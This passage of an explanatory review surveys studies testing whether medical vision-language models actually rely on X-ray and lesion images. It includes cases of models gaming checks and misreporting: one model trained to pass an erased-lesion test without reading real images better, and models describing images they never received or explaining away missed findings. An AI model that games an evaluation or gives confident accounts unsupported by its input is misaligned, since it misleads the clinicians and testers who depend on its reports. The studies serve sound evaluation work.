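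Asadi and colleagues took this furthest by training a small language model, which cannot process images, on the questions from a large chest X-ray benchmark. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat every leading model and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average.

These results are stronger evidence against the benchmarks than against the models. A model that can answer a question without the image may still use the image when it has one. To find out whether it does, testers have to change the image and keep the question the same.

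Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, asked models yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays and then changed the images. They swapped in another patient's X-ray, for which the correct answer was either the opposite or the same. They also blacked out either the region that radiologists had marked as showing the finding or an equally large region elsewhere. For comparison, they tested narrow classifiers, one per finding, built on the frozen foundation model RAD-DINO. The table shows how many of each model's originally correct answers changed.

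| Model | Opposite-answer X-ray | Same-answer X-ray | Marked region hidden | Matched region hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO classifiers | 59.5% | 17.7% | 6.3% | 2.8% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 53.6% | 22.3% | 29.8% | 9.6% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 53.5% | 23.9% | 33.5% | 15.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 48.4% | 25.7% | 17.5% | 13.5% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

LLaVA-Med-7B answered yes to every question. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed its answers about equally often after either swap. The other general models used the image, but they kept about half of their originally correct answers when the new X-ray made those answers wrong.

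The narrow classifiers followed the new X-ray best but depended least on the region where the finding was. They may have been responding to devices or other cues elsewhere in the image. But some evidence of a disease can lie outside the marked region. When two radiologists read images with that region hidden, one changed 38% of the correct answers and the other 13%. So this comparison doesn't clearly favor the narrow or the broad models.

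The most recent test, *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues, 2026), covers nine commercial models: GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The researchers used software to replace 219 lesions with plausible tissue. As a control, they made the same edit elsewhere in each image and left the lesion in place.

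The models correctly reported a lesion in 83% to 89% of the images that had one. After the lesion was edited out, they still reported it in 41% (Gemini 4 Argon) to 62% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) of the images. They also reported a lesion in 9% to 31% of unedited images without one. None of them reported a finding on a blank image, so the question alone was not enough to produce a yes.

Specialists who reviewed 36 of the erasures without being told which images were edited still saw the finding in 16. On the other 20, the models reported the finding 43% of the time (95% confidence interval 32% to 56%). The surrounding tissue, an instrument in view and traces of the editing could all have contributed. The test included no narrow classifier, so it does not show that a narrow model would have done better.

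The evidence from the first comparison suggests only that wider training may weaken, but does not remove, a model's reliance on drains and signs of which hospital produced the image. General-purpose models can also rely on shortcuts in the text.

### Are broader models harder to check?

Lotfinia et al. and Gurram et al. made general-purpose models testable by giving them a narrow task, a fixed yes-or-no question. Gurram et al. could then test GPT-6 Astra from the outside, much like a classifier. This suggests that a model can be checked this way when its use is narrow, even if the model itself is not, which fits Konrad et al.'s use of "narrow" to describe the deployment.

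However, the result holds only for that wording of the question. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* reports that HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B detected 0.2% of lung nodules when asked for an answer and a short explanation, but 79% when forced to answer in one word. False alarms rose by about as much, so the model had not become better at telling ill patients from healthy ones. Adding examples to the prompt can also change which patients a model misjudges. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (Janizek, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which added examples made GPT-4o better at judging skin lesions on darker skin and worse on lighter skin. An image classifier has no prompt, so a hospital cannot change its error rate by rephrasing a question.

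A longer list of possible findings also requires more testing. HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B detected none of 432 collapsed lungs in NIH images and none of 432 in a second collection, including the 144 largest. Their average accuracy across seven findings was 53% and 52%, where guessing gives 50%, so the averages already indicated a problem. The average was less informative for MedGemma-4B, which scored highest of the five models at 70%. It caught 95% of atelectasis cases but wrongly flagged 68% of the patients without the condition. Narrow models with many outputs also need separate results for each finding, as the 124-finding chest X-ray product does, but their developers know the full list beforehand.

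General-purpose models can explain their answers, unlike a classifier that returns only a score, but these explanations don't necessarily make them easier to check. The two models that missed every collapsed lung produced fluent explanations that listed the signs of the condition and described them as absent. Asadi and colleagues found that leading models often described images they had not been given, in text that looked just like their descriptions of real images.

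Access to a model's internals can help, but users of commercial models rarely have it. Janizek and colleagues developed a method that ranks thousands of visual concepts by how strongly each affects a model's answer. They tested it on artificial images in which a misleading feature's correlation with the label was the reverse of what it had been in training. It identified the direction of the feature's effect 92% of the time, compared with 18% for a method that used only correlations between image features and answers. Janizek's method requires the model's gradients, so the team had to study an open model with similar behaviour to investigate the GPT-4o result.

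A model can also learn to pass a test on altered images without getting better at reading ordinary ones. Gurram and colleagues trained a small model, MedScope-4B, on images with erased lesions. In testing, it reported only 10% of the erased lesions as present and was still correct on 85% of the images with lesions. But on 103 pairs of unedited colonoscopy frames, one with a polyp and one without, it did no better than the model they started from. Adding unedited images to the training improved results on images from a hospital outside the training data.

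The evidence suggests that general-purpose models take more work to check than narrow ones, because testers have to cover more questions, wordings and findings. These studies do not show how much more, since none compared how many shortcuts testers found in a narrow and a broad model in the same amount of time.
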